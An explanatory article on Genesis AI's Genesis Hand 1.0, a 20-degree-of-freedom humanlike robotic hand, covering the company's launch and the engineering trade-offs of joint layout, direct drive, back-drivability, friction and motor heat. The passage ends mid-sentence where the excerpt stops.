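# Genesis Hand 1.0: the 20-degree-of-freedom robotic hand Genesis AI unveiled with GENE-26.5

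## What Genesis AI announced and what it has published about the hand

Genesis AI, a robotics company with headquarters in Paris and San Carlos, California, unveiled Genesis Hand 1.0 on 6 May 2026. The robotic hand has five fingers, is the same size as a human hand, and can make 20 independent motor-driven movements. A soft material covers its palm and fingers. The company showed it together with GENE-26.5, its model for controlling robots, which takes in camera images, touch, joint positions and instructions in ordinary language and outputs movements. The company wants the hand to be this close to a human one because tools and workplaces already suit human hands, and because recordings of people at work are easier to turn into training data when the robot's hand has the same shape as theirs.

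### The company and its turn to hardware

Zhou Xian, the chief executive, founded Genesis AI with Théophile Gervet, its president and a former research scientist at the French AI company Mistral AI. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) dates the founding to 2024, while *French startup unveils AI model for robots and human-like hand* (Marchandon, 2026) dates it to early 2025. The news site Mugglehead reported in July 2025 that the two had started the company in December 2024, so the dates probably differ by only weeks.

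In July 2025 the company announced a $105 million seed round (a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors), led by the venture capital firms Eclipse and Khosla Ventures. According to Marchandon, it was one of the largest first rounds in France and equalled the record set by Mistral AI. Other investors included the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel.

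At that point, according to Mugglehead, Genesis AI was building a universal foundation model for robots and a "horizontal" robotics platform. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The wording suggests a supplier of software to other robot makers. That idea partly survives, since the company told Reuters in May 2026 that GENE-26.5 could run robots from other manufacturers, but by then it was also designing hardware. Gervet explained why in a 2026 interview with Journal du Net, *Il fallait construire notre propre robot et adopter une approche full stack* (roughly, "We had to build our own robot and take a full-stack approach"). Full-stack means that one company designs every layer, from the motors to the model.

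Gervet argues for a humanlike hand because of the data available to train robots. Language models learn from the internet, but robots that handle objects have no comparable source. The closest, he told Journal du Net, is the hundreds of millions of hours people spend using their hands in hundreds of thousands of different places. A robot can draw on that only if its arms and hands are close to human ones. He said that if people had six fingers, the company's robots would too.

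*GENE-26.5* (2026), Genesis AI's technical post for the launch, also argues that a weakness in any layer, such as a slow controller or an inaccurate motor, limits the whole robot however good the model is, and that some problems that look like training problems become easier once the hardware changes. Its main example is the shortage of data. Human movements do not transfer directly to a robot hand of a different build, a mismatch that roboticists call the embodiment gap. A developer can try to close the gap with better conversion software or a more humanlike hand, and Genesis AI chose the hand. Whether that choice works depends a good deal on how strong and durable such a hand can be, and the company has published very little about this.

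### The launch of 6 May 2026

Genesis AI's launch press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), covers a model, a hand, a simulator and a sensor glove that records its wearer's movements. The model's name gives the year and month of its release. The company and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of data to train the model, using gloves, cameras worn by people at work and ordinary video of people handling things.

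A video released with the announcement shows a two-armed robot cooking a meal, making a smoothie, transferring liquid with a laboratory pipette, bundling and taping electrical cables, solving a Rubik's Cube, picking up four objects at once with one hand, and playing the piano. Genesis AI filmed these tasks on a different hardware platform from Genesis Hand 1.0. Its technical post describes GENE-26.5 as running on existing equipment and the new hand as "the next step in our hardware roadmap". The video is therefore evidence about the model and that earlier equipment, and only indirectly about the new hand.

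In its press release, Genesis AI described GENE-26.5 as the first robotic "brain" to give robots human-level manipulation, but in its much more detailed technical post, it called the model "an early but important step" towards that level. The trade publication The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) repeats the stronger claim, attributing it to the company, and includes no test of it.

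The simulator, Genesis World, is meant to speed up testing by running attempts in software. On real machines, every attempt needs one robot and one person watching it, and developers have to start again with each new version of the model. Each point on one chart in the technical post represents 200 test set-ups and more than 150 hours of robot running time, and Genesis AI estimates that producing the whole chart with physical robots would have taken 2,700 hours. Such tests are useful only if a model that does well in simulation also does well in reality. The company said in the press release that robots perform similarly in both, but left the evidence for a later publication.

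### Degrees of freedom, driven joints and grippers

The published description of the hand consists largely of a few technical terms. The most important is *degree of freedom*, which means one independent way a mechanism can move. A door on its hinges has one. An index finger has four, because it can bend and swing from side to side at the base knuckle, and bend at each of the two joints further along.

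Not every degree of freedom is driven. The front wheels of a supermarket trolley swivel as it moves, but no motor turns them. An *active* degree of freedom has its own motor, so the controller can move it while everything else stays still.

An *underactuated* hand has fewer motors than degrees of freedom. Children make a simple version from cardboard, with a string running along the inside of each finger. Pulling the string curls the whole finger. If the lowest segment meets a cup, the string keeps folding the outer segments until they also lie against the cup. A single motor can therefore wrap a finger around an object of unknown shape. However, nobody can straighten the cardboard fingertip while keeping the knuckle bent. The degree of underactuation varies between hands. *Dexterous bimanual manipulation*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes a robotic hand with four fingers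 of three segments each, in which motors drive 14 of the 18 degrees of freedom.

The *two-finger gripper* is much simpler than any of these. Like kitchen tongs, it only opens and closes, which is one degree of freedom, so the arm has to make every other movement. A cook holding a lemon in tongs can turn it over only by turning the wrist, or by putting it down and picking it up another way. Grippers can still do a lot of useful work, and Gervet told Journal du Net that most robots have them, but he objects that they make data collection much harder. People do not normally work with tongs, so someone has to produce the training data specially, by steering a robot or carrying a hand-held gripper through the task.

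### The published properties

Genesis AI's technical post contains one short paragraph on Genesis Hand 1.0 and a clip that shows it next to a human hand and in motion. The paragraph gives these properties:

- The hand has 20 active degrees of freedom.
- All 20 are back-drivable, which means that an outside push on a finger turns the motor behind it. A child's tricycle with pedals fixed to the front wheel behaves this way: when someone pushes it along, the wheel turns the pedals. A screw-type car jack does not: turning the handle raises the car, but the weight of the car cannot turn the handle.
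- The hand is direct-drive. Strictly, this means that a motor turns a joint with no gears between them, as in a record player whose platter sits on the motor shaft. Makers of robotic hands also use the term more loosely, for motors placed at the joints instead of in the forearm with cables running to the fingers. The company does not specify which it means.
- The hand is a "true 1:1 size match" with the human hand.
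- Soft material covers the palm and fingers, to imitate the way human skin gives on contact.

The post gives no motor count and doesn't show where the motors sit. It could be inferred that the hand contains 20 motors, because 20 active degrees of freedom imply 20 motors if each has its own, and the term "direct drive" suggests that the motors are close to the joints. The post also omits how the 20 movements are divided among the thumb, fingers and palm. The statement about size is imprecise, because human hands vary a lot and the company gives no length or width.

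### What a data sheet would add

Genesis AI's launch documents, its June announcement of a robot with its own hands, and its home page all omit the following measurements of the hand, which an engineer would want when choosing one for a robot:

| Missing figure | What it would tell a buyer |
| --- | --- |
| Joint ranges | How far each joint bends or spreads, and so which grips the hand can form |
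| Joint torque | How strongly each joint can turn |
| Fingertip force | How hard the hand can press or pinch |
| Weight | How much of the arm's lifting capacity the hand itself uses up |
| Repeatability | How closely a finger returns to the same point each time |
| Lifetime | How long the hand works before parts wear out |
| Price | Whether the hand makes sense where a gripper would do |

The number of degrees of freedom does not show how strong a hand is. CEA-List says a finger on its own hand exerts a force of 20 newtons, enough to lift 2 kilograms. Genesis Hand 1.0 has more driven movements than that hand, but it could be several times weaker or stronger and still fit its published description. The measurements of delay and tracking error in the technical post are for the robot's arms.

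Genesis AI has added little since May. In early September, its home page, *Eno* (2026), listed the same 20 active, back-drivable degrees of freedom and one-to-one size for the hands of a complete robot.

### Eno and its first customers

That robot is Eno, which Genesis AI presented on 16 June 2026 in *Meet Eno* (2026). It has two arms on a tower of hinged panels that rises from a wheeled base. The panels adjust the robot's height and reach, and fold down to about the size of a checked suitcase when the work is done. Eno has no head. Gervet told Journal du Net that Genesis AI chose wheels over legs after long discussions with industrial companies, which preferred a machine that does not fall over when it breaks down. Wheels also let the robot run longer on its battery.

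Genesis AI fits Eno with what it calls its proprietary hands. It does not call them Genesis Hand 1.0 in the June announcement or on its home page, but they are probably the same design or a close descendant, because the figures match.

As of June, the company planned to begin production and "targeted customer deployments" by the end of 2026. It would start with factories, logistics companies and laboratories, then move to hotels and hospitals, and later to private homes. A company photograph in The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) shows Eno moving boxes in a warehouse in Sunnyvale, California, which requires much less finger dexterity than pipetting. Also in June, Genesis AI and LG CNS, a South Korean technology company, announced that they would assess Eno for manufacturing and logistics. EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot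 Business* (2026) reports that the assessment would cover LG's own operations and LG CNS's industrial customers in the United States, with a pilot project to work out how the robots might fit in.

Marchandon and Sterling (2026), in *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*, reported on 17 November that the company was testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027. This fits the June plan if a "targeted" deployment can mean a few robots on trial, but it is still some way from routine work. The company's priority market also changed. In May Gervet told Reuters that Genesis AI was prioritising Europe, and it was in advanced talks with potential customers in France, Germany and Italy. By November Zhou was putting the United States first, with American contract manufacturers and an American supply chain.

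The $500 million Genesis AI raised in November will pay for more Eno robots, data collection and training. Zhou also told Marchandon and Sterling that part of it would go into improving how the robot handles objects with its hands, so the hands that customers receive in 2027 may differ from the one the company showed in May 2026.

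## What twenty independently driven joints allow

The human hand has at least 20 degrees of freedom, so a robotic hand with 20 motor-driven ones can in principle copy most of its movements. Engineers disagree about whether a robot needs that many, and some have built capable hands with far fewer.

### The joints of the human hand

Each of the four fingers has three joints that give it four degrees of freedom, for a total of 16. The sideways swing at the base knuckle lets people spread their fingers.

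The thumb also has three joints. The most mobile is the saddle joint at its base, near the wrist, where one bone sits on the other like a rider on a horse and can rock forwards and backwards or from side to side. This joint lets the thumb swing across the palm until its pad faces the pads of the fingers. People need this movement, called opposition, to pinch a coin between thumb and fingertip. The other two joints mainly bend, so the thumb also has four degrees of freedom, which brings the total to 20.

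The palm moves too. Four long bones run through it from the wrist to the knuckles, and according to *The Latest Research Progress on Bionic Artificial Hands*, their range of movement increases from the index finger to the little finger. The bone behind the little finger also rotates as it bends, which cups the palm, as when people scoop up water.

Published counts of the human hand's degrees of freedom differ mainly because researchers draw the boundary of the hand in different places. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 as a minimum and cites a count of 24 that includes the hollowing of the palm. *3D active workspace of human hand anatomical model* gives 22, with 19 in the fingers and thumb and three in the wrist. *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* gives 28, partly because it includes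 a fifth degree of freedom in the thumb and small movements between the wrist bones.

Even hands with the same number of degrees of freedom can move differently. *A Human Gesture Mapping Method to Control a Multi‐Functional Hand* gives a complete hand about 30 degrees of freedom, then simplifies it to 20 for calculations. Only 14 of those 20 are finger and thumb joints, and none of these joints allows spreading. The other six describe the palm's position and orientation.

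People cannot move all these joints separately. Tendons link the last two joints of each finger, so most people cannot bend a fingertip while keeping the joint below it straight. Bending one finger also tends to move its neighbours, and Fabisch and colleagues note that this effect grows with the force applied. A robotic hand with 20 separately driven joints would therefore be able to move them more independently than a human hand can.

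### Four joints per digit

Robotic hands with 20 driven joints usually have four in each of the five digits. Each finger has three joints for bending and one for spreading, while the thumb has two at its base and one at each of the two knuckles further along. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more than 40 hands, including the Wuji Hand, a commercial product with four driven joints in every digit.

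Genesis AI has not published the joint layout of Genesis Hand 1.0. Its technical post says that a robotic hand should closely match the human hand's "kinematic structure", the arrangement of its joints, so four joints per digit is likely, though there are other ways to reach 20. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a well-known research hand, has 24 joints but only 20 that a controller can move separately. *A Modular Approach to the Embodiment of Hand Motions from Human Demonstrations* (2022) explains that the last two joints of each finger are coupled, much as they are in a person.

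A layout with four joints per digit uses all 20 and leaves the palm rigid. Many models of the human hand also treat the palm as rigid. *Marker-based 3D motion analysis of the fingers* (Eckenweber, Thielen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies that tracked finger movement with markers on the skin. Fourteen modelled the whole hand, and only one of those lists the palm joints behind the ring and little fingers among its measurements.

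In *ISyHand*, Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues (2025) measured how much a moving palm helps. Their hand has three fingers, a thumb and 18 driven joints, two of them in the palm. In simulation, they trained software to turn a cube in the hand to one target orientation after another, then repeated the training with the palm joints removed. After long training, the hand with the moving palm managed a median of 70 successful turns in a row, and the rigid version managed 60. The moving palm helped this design, but two other hands with rigid palms and 16 joints, the Allegro and the LEAP, did about as well without one, managing 69 and 71.

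The thumb might also need a fifth joint, and *CATCH-919 Hand* (2018) gives a geometric argument for it. Two joints let the thumb tip reach any point within a ring on a flat surface, and a third lets it do so at a chosen angle. A fourth, at right angles to the others, extends this to three dimensions. The fifth lets the pad of the thumb lie flat against the pads of the other fingers, which makes the pinch firmer.

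### Positioning a fingertip

The same geometry gives the position of any fingertip. Consider a finger that bends but does not spread, with segments of length L₁, L₂ and L₃, counted from the knuckle. The three joints bend by the angles θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. Each bend tilts everything beyond it, so the angles add up along the finger:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + L₃ cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂) + L₃ sin(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)

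Here x is how far the fingertip lies in front of the base knuckle, and y is how far it has curled towards the palm.

Suppose the segments are 45, 25 and 20 mm long, roughly the size of an adult's finger, and the joints bend by 30, 40 and 20 degrees. The segments then point 30, 70 and 90 degrees away from straight. Their contributions add up to x = 47.5 mm and y = 66.0 mm, so by Pythagoras's theorem the fingertip is about 81 mm from the base knuckle.

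If the base knuckle is off by one degree, the whole finger rotates with it and the tip, 81 mm away, moves by about 1.4 mm (81 mm × 0.0175 radians). The same error at the middle joint moves the tip by about 0.8 mm, and at the last joint by about 0.3 mm, because those joints are closer to the tip. If all three joints are off by one degree in the same direction, the tip misses by about 2.5 mm.

Errors of this size matter for Genesis AI's pipetting task, which the company says needs millimetre-level precision. One step is screwing a cap about 1 cm wide onto a tube. To keep the fingertip in the example within 1 mm of its target, the base knuckle would have to be accurate to about 0.7 degrees, even if every other joint in the hand and arm were perfect. A robot can use cameras and touch to correct some of the error as it moves, if its motors can make such small adjustments. Adding joints does not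 in itself make a fingertip more accurate, since each joint adds its own error.

Two bending joints are enough to bring a fingertip to a given point, but the finger's angle there is largely fixed. A third independently driven joint lets the controller vary that angle, so the finger can press a button with its very tip or lay its soft pad flat against the button. A robotic hand that couples the last two joints of each finger loses most of this control.

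### Moving an object within the hand

*In-hand manipulation* means moving or turning an object with the fingers of the hand that holds it, as a person does when shifting a pen into position to write. A solid object can move along three axes (up and down, left and right, forwards and backwards) and turn around each of them, which makes six independent ways to move.

Three fingers with three joints each can move a held object in all six ways. When the fingertips grip a ball at three points that are not in a straight line, the points form a triangle fixed to the ball, so the ball moves with the triangle. Three joints can place one fingertip anywhere within its reach, so nine joints control the nine coordinates of the three fingertips. Because the ball is solid, the triangle's three sides must keep their lengths, which leaves six independent motions, matching the six ways the ball can move. The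 motors use the other three degrees of freedom to control how hard the fingertips squeeze the ball, so that it does not slip.

Two fingertips would not be enough under the same conditions, because the ball could still spin around the line between them, like corn on the cob held by a skewer at each end.

According to *Planning for Dexterous Ungrasping* (2021), a hand needs at least nine joints if its contacts are rigid, have friction, and neither roll nor slide. Engineers have known this for decades. Salisbury and Craig analysed the mobility of different designs in *Articulated Hands*, and the Salisbury Hand has exactly nine joints, three on each of its three fingers.

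A finger with a soft tip needs another joint to turn a ball. A hard fingertip touches the ball at a point and can pivot there, but a soft one spreads over a small area and resists twisting, so it has to turn with the ball. *Enumeration, structural and dimensional synthesis of robotic hands* (2018) describes a computer search through possible layouts for a hand with soft fingertips. The only layout that met all the requirements had three fingers with four joints each and no wrist. Genesis Hand 1.0 has soft fingers, so this is the more relevant result. If the hand has four joints per digit, its thumb, index finger and middle finger together have the 12 joints needed.

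That would leave eight joints in the ring and little fingers, and they have several uses:

- **Regrasping.** Fingers can turn an object only so far before they reach the end of their range. With spare fingers, some can keep hold of the object while others let go and take a new position. Genesis AI's pipetting task includes a regrasp of this kind, when the robot shifts the pipette in its hand before hanging it back on the rack.
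- **Holding several objects.** In another of the company's tasks, the robot picks up four objects of different sizes with one hand, using a different grip for each. The fingers already holding something have to stay still while the others reach for the next object.
- **Using a tool while steadying it.** A person using a pipette wraps the fingers around the barrel and presses the plunger with the thumb. If the fingers loosened every time the thumb moved, the tip would wander.

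Engineers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, demonstrated this independence with a five-fingered hand they bought that has 20 driven joints. They attached a battery and a small computer, and trained the hand in simulation to stand and walk on its fingertips (DeGeurin, 2026, *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’*). It can press keyboard keys with some fingers while balancing on the rest.

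### Whether a hand needs so many joints

In the 1988 thesis *Grasping with Mechanical Intelligence*, Ulrich proposed simpler hands, with three to five degrees of freedom, because hands with nine or more were difficult to control and most robots still used simple grippers.

A more recent challenge comes from *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026), in which researchers at the University of California San Diego and Amazon used a computer program to design hands from recordings of people. They took the positions of the thumb tip and index fingertip from more than four million frames of everyday tasks. They described a possible hand as two branches growing from a wrist, with adjustable lengths and joint directions. The program calculated how far this hand's fingertips would be from the person's, adjusted the design and the joint angles together to reduce the distance, and repeated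 this thousands of times. It also penalised jerky movements, unnecessarily long segments and collisions between segments.

The researchers compared their designs with the thumbs and index fingers of two commercial hands:

| Hand | Average fingertip error |
| --- | --- |
| Generated, 3 joints | 8.14 mm |
| Generated, 4 joints | 5.53 mm |
| Generated, 5 joints | 2.84 mm |
| Generated, 6 joints | 0.24 mm |
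| XHand, 6 joints | 7.40 mm |
| Inspire Hand | 31.17 mm |

The sixth joint makes such a difference because two fingertips have three coordinates each, and five joints cannot control all six independently. The XHand's result shows that the positions and directions of the joints matter as well as their number.

These errors measure how well each hand's geometry fits the recorded movements and do not include the errors of real motors. The researchers also 3D-printed the six-joint hand, and a remote operator used it to pinch and lift a thin napkin. In another test, it traced a circle with one fingertip while tracing a square with the other.

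They also made hands for single tasks, with three motors and extra joints mechanically linked to the driven ones. One built to insert a key had an average error of 1.10 mm, compared with 2.93 mm for a three-joint hand without the links. A well-chosen link can therefore partly replace a motor, as long as the hand always makes the same kind of movement.

The researchers call the six-joint hand "general-purpose", but it has only two fingers. It should be compared with the thumb and index finger of a five-fingered hand, which have eight joints at four per digit, so it saves two joints rather than 14. At three joints per finger, placing five fingertips independently takes at least 15 joints. The study leaves out the palm, the object's shape and the forces on the object. The printed joints can wear out or break under heavy loads.

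Other engineers have asked which joints people use most, often using the GRASP taxonomy, a catalogue of 33 ways in which people hold things. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) lists the movements that each grasp requires besides the bending of the fingers. Thumb opposition appears in 22 grasps, sideways movement of the index finger in ten, and sideways movement of the little finger in only four. The paper's five-fingered hand has 12 motors and omits the little finger's sideways movement. *Design of an Adaptive Modular Anthropomorphic Dexterous Hand for Human-like Manipulation* (2025) similarly describes a hand whose ring and little fingers have no motors for sideways movement and move that way only when pushed.

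This suggests that spreading the little finger is one of the least useful of the 20 movements. But the catalogue lists ways of holding an object still, and a joint that hardly matters for holding a screwdriver could matter more for turning it around in the hand.

Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers, published between 2019 and 2025, on 93 different hands. They recorded the kinds of task each hand had performed and, for in-hand manipulation, the number of directions in which it had moved the object. Hands with more joints had performed a wider range of tasks, with a correlation of 0.50 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they found no significant link between the number of joints and the number of directions. Some hands with only four motors had moved an object in all six directions, and one gripper with a single motor had managed three by pushing the object against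 its surroundings.

The minimum of nine joints applies only when the contacts stay fixed, so those hands do not contradict it. A hand can use fewer if it lets the object roll or slide, or if its joints are springy. A hand with four motors still cannot control six directions independently at the same moment, so it probably has to combine several moves to reach some positions.

Fabisch and colleagues conclude from these results that in-hand manipulation does not benefit from a humanlike design, but their data support a weaker claim. The main comparison for in-hand manipulation included only 31 hands, and the correlation with the number of joints was 0.36, which is positive but could be due to chance. They also note that researchers rarely push complex hands to their limits, and that most studies show an object moving in only one to three directions.

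A robotic hand does not have to look like a human one. AZoRobotics' *Could This Simple Robot Outmaneuver a Human Hand?* (2026) describes the BioflexBot, a coiled spring inside a shell that two supplies of compressed air can bend and stretch. It can pinch an acupuncture needle, transfer liquid with a pipette, and turn a bottle cap almost four times as far as a human hand can. Its developers have not yet made it fully automatic, but it can do at least part of a laboratory job that Genesis AI uses to show the value of dexterous hands.

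### The case for driving every joint

Supporters of complex hands reply that doing a few tasks is different from doing most of them. Richardson and colleagues write that hands with fewer motors than joints close around an object well but lack the dexterity to manipulate it reliably. *DexLink Hand* (2026) gives rolling a ball and reorienting a pen as examples of tasks that the Shadow Hand can do and simple grippers cannot. A company that sells one robot for kitchens, laboratories and factories cannot predict which movements the robot will need, so a hand built around a single task is of little use.

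According to Pei, the electronics company Xiaomi published an analysis of 1,827 factory procedures in which hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had 15–38% higher average success at holding objects stably than hands with 6 to 15. The benefit diminished above 23. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand itself, and the study was not a controlled experiment, but the result agrees with the link Fabisch and colleagues found between the number of joints and the range of tasks.

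Xiaomi's analysis, however, does not support a separate motor for every joint, because it found that some joints move together so consistently that one motor could drive both. For example, the last joint of a finger follows the joint before it by about a third. Pei notes that cheap hands now routinely manage all 33 grasps in the catalogue, so grasp tests no longer separate good designs from mediocre ones. One such hand could press with an average peak force of only about 2 newtons at the fingertip, roughly the weight of a small apple.

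The other argument for a complete set of joints is about training. Shaw (2026), in *Designing and Teaching Dexterous Robot Hands*, argues that robotic hands can learn from videos of people because their structure is similar to that of human hands. Each missing joint widens the embodiment gap, the physical difference between the robot's hand and a person's. For Genesis AI, this may be a better reason for 20 driven joints than any single task. However, fitting 20 motors into a human-sized hand limits how large and strong each one can be.

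## Motors inside the hand: force, yielding and heat

A motor small enough to fit inside a finger spins fast but with little torque. According to Pei, hands with many joints typically contain 16 to 20 motors only 6 to 8 mm across, about the width of a pencil. The hand has to convert their rotation into slower, stronger movement at the joints. Some designers put a motor and gears at each joint. Others pull the joints with cables from motors in the forearm, or push them with rigid rods.

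### From motor to fingertip

A motor at the joint uses electric current in its windings to produce torque, or turning force, and a gearbox increases that torque by reducing the speed. At a gear ratio of 100:1, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint receives 100 times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction. The finger acts as a lever, so the force at the fingertip is the joint's torque divided by the distance from the joint to the tip.

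This arrangement loses accuracy mainly through backlash, the small gap between meshing gear teeth that lets a joint move slightly while the motor is still. With half a degree of backlash at the base knuckle, the tip of a 90 mm finger can move 0.8 mm, which is most of the error that a task with millimetre precision allows. Pei still counts low backlash among the strengths of these hands, because there is little besides the gearbox between the motor and the joint.

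Gears can also link joints that are supposed to move separately. *RAPID Hand Prototype* (2025) describes a finger in which the drive to the last joint passes through the middle joint. When the middle joint bends, a gear on the moving segment rolls around a stationary gear, which makes the last joint bend too. The gear ratio determines how far it bends, so software can cancel the extra movement by turning the last joint's motor the other way.

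In a hand with *tendon drive*, a motor in the forearm winds in a cable that runs through the wrist and pulls on the finger a short distance from the joint's axis. The joint's torque is the tension in the cable multiplied by that distance. *Motor Unit*, part of the documentation for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, describes 20 forearm motors with two cables each, so each motor can pull its joint in either direction. The smaller motors have a gear ratio of 131:1 and can safely sustain a tension of 65 newtons. If the cable ran 10 mm from the axis, this tension would give the joint 0.65 newton metres (N·m) of torque, enough to press with about 7 newtons at the tip of a 90 mm finger.

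Cables stretch, and they rub wherever they bend. If a cable stretches by half a millimetre and runs 10 mm from the joint's axis, the joint is off by almost 3 degrees and the fingertip by 4.5 mm. Friction follows the capstan equation, which also explains why a sailor can hold a ship with a rope wound around a post:

T_out = T_in × e^(−μφ)

T_in is the tension at the motor, T_out the tension at the finger, μ the coefficient of friction and φ the total angle of the bends in radians. With a coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to 180 degrees, the cable loses 27% of its tension to friction before it reaches the finger. When the motor lets the cable out, friction acts in the opposite direction, so one motor position can correspond to two finger positions.

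The bends also change whenever the arm moves. *MM-Hand* (2026), which describes a 21-joint hand with long cables, calls it impractical to predict a finger's position accurately from the motor's position. The hand's designers put an angle sensor on each joint and let the controller correct the error. They also limit how fast the motors release the cables, because the springs that straighten the fingers would otherwise be too slow to take up the slack.

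*Linkages* are rigid rods, often pushed by a small motor that turns a screw. They don't stretch or go slack, and Pei describes linkage hands as strong, durable and cheap. Most of these hands have six motors for 11 or 12 joints, so a single motor bends several joints together and the controller cannot correct one without moving the others. Shin and Jung (2026), in *Doing More with Less*, point out that the leverage of the rods can also vary as the finger bends, so the same motor effort can produce different forces in different positions.

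Linkages do not have to couple joints, however. *A fully articulated humanoid dexterous hand with human-level joint structure* (2026) presents Torch-Hand, which uses screws and rods throughout and has 21 independently controllable degrees of freedom. Linkage hands can also withstand more force than they can exert. *DexLink Hand* reports that each finger exerts just over 6 newtons but withstands more than 60, presumably because the mechanism, rather than the motor, carries most of that load.

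### What hand makers mean by direct drive

Strictly speaking, a direct-drive joint has no gears, but hand makers often use the term for any hand with built-in motors and no cables. A ROBOTIS engineer contrasts "Direct Drive" with tendons and linkages in *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues call their hand "directly-driven" in *MIDAS Hand* (2026), even though rigid linkages connect its motors to its joints. The three-fingered hand in *GEX* (2025) has "direct joint drive" and a gear ratio of 288:1.

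*Quasi-direct drive* is a compromise that combines a relatively strong motor with a low gear ratio. *DexWrist* (2025) describes a robotic wrist of this type with a ratio of 13:1.

Genesis AI calls Genesis Hand 1.0 direct-drive and has not published a gear ratio, but the hand very probably has gears. Pressing with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, at the tip of a straight 90 mm finger takes 0.9 N·m at the base knuckle. The motor in DexWrist, built for a joint much larger than a knuckle, has a rated torque of about 0.25 N·m. A motor small enough for a human-sized hand would be weaker, so without gears the finger could press only very lightly.

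### Why some fingers yield and others do not

Genesis AI also says that all 20 driven joints are back-drivable, meaning that a push on the finger turns the motor. How easily the motor turns depends on friction and on *reflected inertia*, the resistance to acceleration that the motor's rotor (its spinning part) adds at the joint.

Gears magnify this resistance twice. Suppose the gear ratio is N and someone pushes the finger so that the joint accelerates. The rotor has to accelerate N times as fast, which takes N times the torque. The gearbox, working backwards, multiplies that torque by N again before the person pushing feels it. The result is:

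J_reflected = N² × J_motor

J_motor is the rotor's own inertia. Reflected inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio, so going from 10:1 to 100:1 multiplies it by 100. DexWrist's rotor has an inertia of 74 g·cm². At 13:1, it adds about 12,500 g·cm² at the wrist, which is 5% of the inertia of a 5 kg object held 7 cm from the axis. At 100:1, the same rotor would add three times the object's inertia.

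This problem is less severe in small motors. For rotors of the same length and material, inertia grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so halving the diameter cuts the inertia to a sixteenth. A finger motor can therefore have a higher gear ratio than a wrist motor and still turn fairly easily when something pushes on the finger, if friction in the gears is low.

Reflected inertia matters most in a collision, and robots that learn by trial and error hit things often. When a moving finger hits a table, the fingertip stops but the rotor is still spinning. A low gear ratio lets the table push the finger back and slow the rotor gradually, whereas with a high ratio the rotor drives the gear teeth hard against a joint that cannot move, and something may break.

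Pei describes two hands that survive collisions in other ways. The Awiwi hand, from the German space agency DLR, has a springy cable drive that withstood a blow from a 500 g hammer. The ORCA hand has joints that pop out of place before they break.

Friction is easier to measure than inertia. Zhu and colleagues switched off a hand's motors, locked every joint except one, and pushed that joint with a force gauge until it moved. Every driven joint of their own four-fingered MIDAS Hand moved at about 0.02 N·m. The joints of the Sharpa Wave, a commercial hand, needed between 0.03 and 0.62 N·m, and those of the Wuji Hand did not move. All three hands have motors inside them and count as directly driven in the loose sense, so a buyer cannot tell from that term alone whether a finger will yield.

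The MIDAS figure corresponds to a push of about 0.2 newtons at the tip of a 90 mm finger. The Sharpa Wave's base knuckle needed 0.35 N·m, or about 4 newtons. Zhu and colleagues pushed slowly, so they measured friction, not reflected inertia. They expect their hand to cope better with sudden loads but did not test it in a collision.

### Estimating force from motor current

Low friction also allows the controller to estimate fingertip force without a force sensor. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, which the controller already measures. Multiplying this torque by the gear ratio gives the torque at the joint, and dividing that by the distance from the joint to the fingertip gives the force.

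Friction in the gears limits the accuracy of the estimate because it can hide changes in force that are too small to overcome it. With the friction that Zhu and colleagues measured, the error could be around 0.2 newtons for a MIDAS finger and 4 newtons at the Sharpa Wave's base knuckle. An error of 0.2 newtons would probably be small enough for handling an egg, but 4 newtons would not.

1X's article *NEO's Hands* argues that most robotic hands have this problem. At the ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 that the company says are common, friction absorbs the contact forces before they reach the motor. 1X has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells a humanoid robot whose hands have ratios of roughly 5:1 to 15:1, but the measurements of the Sharpa Wave and Wuji hands also support it.

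Current is also a poor indicator of where the contact is. A force of 5 newtons at the fingertip produces the same torque at the base knuckle as 10 newtons halfway along the finger. Comparing the torques at several joints narrows down the location, but a hand needs sensors on its surface to locate a contact reliably.

### The price of a firm grip

A joint that yields to a push also yields to the weight of a held object unless its motor resists. A hand with such joints therefore draws current for as long as it grips, even when nothing moves.

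In the example of the straight 90 mm finger pressing with 10 newtons, the base knuckle needs the most torque, 0.9 N·m, because it is furthest from the tip. If the outer segments are 25 and 20 mm long, the middle joint needs 0.45 N·m and the last joint 0.2 N·m.

The heat produced in a motor's windings is proportional to the square of the current, and so to the square of the torque. Pressing with 20 newtons instead of 10 produces four times as much heat. Gears reduce the torque the motor has to supply, which cuts the heat but makes the finger harder to push back. The table shows this for the same motor at three gear ratios, ignoring friction:

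| Gear ratio | Motor torque needed for 0.9 N·m at the joint | Heat, compared with 100:1 | Reflected inertia, compared with 10:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:1 | 0.090 N·m | 100 times | 1 |
| 30:1 | 0.030 N·m | 11 times | 9 times |
| 100:1 | 0.009 N·m | 1 | 100 times |

Improving the value in one of the last two columns worsens the value in the other. A larger motor would help because it produces less heat for the same torque and has more surface area to release that heat, but a finger has no room for one.

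How long the motor can keep this up depends on how quickly the heat escapes. *RAIPAL* (2026), on an arm for humanoid robots, uses this formula:

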